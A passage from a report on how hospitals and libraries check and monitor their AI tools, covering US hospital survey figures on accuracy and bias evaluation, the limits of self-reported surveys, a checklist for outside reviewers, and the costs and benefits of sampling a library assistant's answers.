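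Even suppliers that could afford the work have little incentive to do it. One workshop participant said developers need customers to want monitoring, because otherwise nobody will pay for the extra feature. The workshops collected opinions but no cost figures, so they can't show whether money, skills or motivation is the main obstacle.

### What US hospitals say they do

Much better data are available for hospitals. The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals every year about their information technology, and since 2023 it has asked whether they check their predictive models on their own patients' data. A typical model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis or of returning to hospital.

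Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed answers that 2,425 hospitals gave in 2023, as summarised in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025). Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models. Among the users, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% had evaluated them for bias, which is when a model works less well for some groups of patients.

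*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives much higher figures for 2024: 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% for evaluation or monitoring after implementation. These do not seem directly comparable with Nong's 2023 figures, because they include hospitals that had checked only a few of their models, while Nong's appear to count only those that had checked all or most. Chang and colleagues, who work for the US health department, also give both measures for both years, which allows a fair comparison.

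| Hospitals using predictive AI that had checked | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| At least a few models after implementation | Not asked | 79% |
| All or most models after implementation | Not asked | 58% |

Only slightly more hospitals checked their models in 2024 than in 2023, but those that did checked more of them. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports nearly the same percentages of hospitals checking all or most of their models. Because it uses the same survey, this confirms the calculation but isn't independent evidence of what hospitals do.

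The result also depends on which hospitals count as users. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) included hospitals whose models run outside the patient record system. In this wider group, 53% monitored most or all of their models after implementation, and about a third did none of the three kinds of check for most of their models. Of that third, 28% were already using generative AI, which is usually harder to evaluate.

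### The gap between hospitals

In 2024, hospitals that belonged to a larger system were far more likely than independent ones to check all or most of their models.

| | Independent hospitals | Hospitals in a system |
|---|---|---|
| Use predictive AI | 37% | 86% |
| Checked for accuracy | 41% | 76% |
| Checked for bias | 31% | 62% |
| Monitored after implementation | 38% | 62% |

The first row covers all hospitals, and the others cover only those that use predictive AI. The gap in accuracy checks between hospital systems and independent hospitals grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024, mostly because of a rise in the hospital systems' figure. The independent hospitals' figure fell from 44% to 41%, but only about 170 of those that responded used predictive AI, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

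Money and skills seem to explain part of the gap. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common in hospitals with higher profit margins and in those that had built their own tools. Nong points out that hospitals with fewer resources tend to buy models off the shelf, which may suit a different patient population from their own. The Epic sepsis model shows how badly a bought model can perform in a new place, so the hospitals that most need to test their models locally may be the least able to do so.

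Nong's team also suggested that hospitals may not always test AI because they underestimate the harm, have no financial incentive, or think nobody requires an evaluation, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. These are the researchers' explanations, since the survey didn't ask for reasons.

Large organisations can be short of resources too. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* describes a 2025 survey of health systems' finance leaders. Only 18% reported a mature AI programme, and three-quarters of those had annual patient revenue above $1 billion, but only half of that group said they had enough resources to implement AI tools.

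### Adoption has moved faster than the evidence

In 2025, 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The share using generative AI built into the patient record system nearly doubled, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The paper describes generative AI use as having more than doubled, but that compares the 77% with the 2024 figure of 32%, which counted only built-in tools.

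Hospitals that used AI for at least one of the 16 purposes on the list used it for an average of nine. If each purpose needed as much checking as the example library's assistant, the average hospital in this group would spend more than 100 hours a week checking them. Some purposes need less checking, and one tool may serve several purposes. Even so, few hospitals can have added staff as fast as they added AI.

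The article covers adoption and doesn't report how many hospitals evaluated their tools. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) did ask hospitals what share of their generative AI tools they had evaluated for accuracy and bias, and what share they had evaluated or monitored after implementation. The survey form from the American Hospital Association (2026) again includes questions on AI.

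### What a ticked box leaves out

All these figures are based on hospitals' own reports. Hospitals report what share of their models they have evaluated, from "all models" to "none". The survey doesn't cover how or how often they did so, what they found or whether they changed anything. A hospital that compared a model's predictions with 50 patient records two years ago can truthfully tick "all models" for monitoring after implementation, and so can one that judges a random sample every week and has twice paused the model.

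The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology. In 2024, 18% of respondents from hospitals using predictive AI didn't know what share of their models had been evaluated or monitored after implementation, and 21% didn't know what share had been evaluated for bias. Only about 3% said they monitored none. Some of those who didn't know may work in hospitals where a clinical department does the checking, but a hospital can hardly be acting on the results if its chief information officer can't say whether anyone checks its models.

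About half of the hospitals didn't respond. The researchers gave more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups, such as hospitals of a certain size or type of ownership. Weighting can't correct for differences between hospitals that responded and those that didn't within the same group, for instance if hospitals that neglect their models are less likely to fill in surveys about them.

The answers about responsibility are also ambiguous. Three-quarters of hospitals (74%) named more than one group as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and 13% named all five on the list. A special committee was the most common answer (66%), followed by department heads (60%), while IT staff came last (41%). Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where the staff who use a model, the risk managers and the internal auditors each check it. Sharing responsibility works if each group has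 a separate task and one of them can pause the model alone, but the survey doesn't show whether hospitals meet these conditions.

Public administration has the same problem with self-reports. The US federal agencies that FedScoop asked about the April 2026 deadline described their own progress. An audit, such as the New York City comptroller's audit of MyCity, is stronger evidence because an outsider examines the system and its records.

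The interviews with national libraries don't provide comparable percentages. A library association that wanted them could reuse the questions put to hospitals, but should add three: the date of the last check, the number of outputs judged, and the most recent decision based on a result.

### A short test for an outside reviewer

A board member, auditor or journalist can find out in about an hour whether an institution looks after an AI system. They don't need technical knowledge, but they should ask for existing records, because an institution can write a good policy the week before a visit.

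| Ask for | A convincing answer | An empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| The person who can switch the system off today | A name, a deputy, and the date they last tested the fallback | "Our AI committee oversees it" |
| The quality at adoption | A dated local measurement with the sample size and model version | The supplier's accuracy figure |
| The last three checks | "24 November, 200 random answers, 19 wrong, none severe", with the judgements attached | Numbers of users and thumbs-up |
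| The limit for action | Minutes that set it before the results came in | "We would act if quality became unacceptable" |
| The last serious fault | The cause, the dates of discovery and repair, and whom the institution told | "We haven't had any" |
| The last change of model | A comparison of old and new answers, and the decision to install or wait | "The supplier handles updates" |
| A decision that went against the system | A pause, a refused update or a narrower range of topics | A list of meetings |
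| The time set aside | Hours on a staff rota | "Everyone keeps an eye on it" |

A single empty answer needn't mean much, because a library may be unable to compare two models if its supplier gave no notice, and a system in use for only a month may not have had a serious fault. But two or three years without any recorded fault or unwelcome decision should make a reviewer suspicious. A small library can pass with a single page of dated notes. If it can't see its search assistant's logs, running ten test searches a month and writing down the results would be a respectable answer.

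Recorded numbers can reveal invented or careless checks. If an assistant is wrong 8% of the time, samples of 200 answers will usually contain between 9 and 24 errors, so a record that shows 16 every week is as implausible as one that shows none. The reviewers' hours should also match the workload. If a library claims to judge 200 answers a week but gives its reviewers two hours, they have 36 seconds per answer, even if no answer is judged twice.

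Finally, the reviewer can ask a librarian from another institution to judge 20 answers that the library marked as correct. If only 2% of the accepted answers were wrong, the chance of finding four or more errors among the 20 would be less than one in 1,000. Finding that many would therefore mean that the reviewers miss many errors or that the two institutions define errors differently. Checking the disputed answers against the written definition should show which.

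### The objection that monitoring becomes paperwork

Some people who do this work think much of it is a waste of time. One of the NIST participants said compliance "has become incredibly burdensome", and that organisations take months to approve even a study that is exempt from full ethical review. Staff who fill in forms about an AI system have less time to look at its outputs. The example library's reviewers could themselves answer about 9,400 questions from the public in 624 hours.

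Measurement can also distort the work. Participants mentioned Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it to control something. If the library's management praises the system owner for a low error rate, the reviewers may start passing borderline answers. Participants also raised the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data are easy to find. A library might report response times every month because its software records them, but never check whether the answers are right. Such reports could do harm by reassuring people, the same danger Green saw in human oversight.

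The objection is right about records that nobody uses. Sampling is pointless if the committee would keep the assistant whatever the samples showed. But several of the problems have practical remedies. The library can keep the owner's performance review separate from the error rate, have someone from outside judge part of the sample, and use the list of judged answers as the report. It can also drop any form that hasn't informed a decision for a year. A run of good samples does inform a decision, because it justifies keeping the system or checking it less often.

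It is harder to say whether the checking is worth 12 hours a week. Suppose the assistant's error rate rises once a year from 8% to 12%, which adds 160 wrong answers a week. With the cumulative sum method, the library notices after about three weeks. If nobody would otherwise have noticed for a year, the checks prevent about 7,800 wrong answers and take less than five minutes of work for each one prevented. But if such a rise happens only once in five years, and complaints would have revealed it after ten weeks, the checks prevent about 1,100 wrong answers in five years and take nearly three hours of work for each.

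Three hours is far too long to spend preventing a wrong shelf number, but may be reasonable if the error would make someone lose a housing benefit. The estimate also leaves out everything else the samples reveal, such as differences in error rates between languages. Still, a library that treats every tool alike will spend much of its time on checks that hardly matter. It would do better to keep checking answers about money and rights weekly, and to cut checks on simple topics first.
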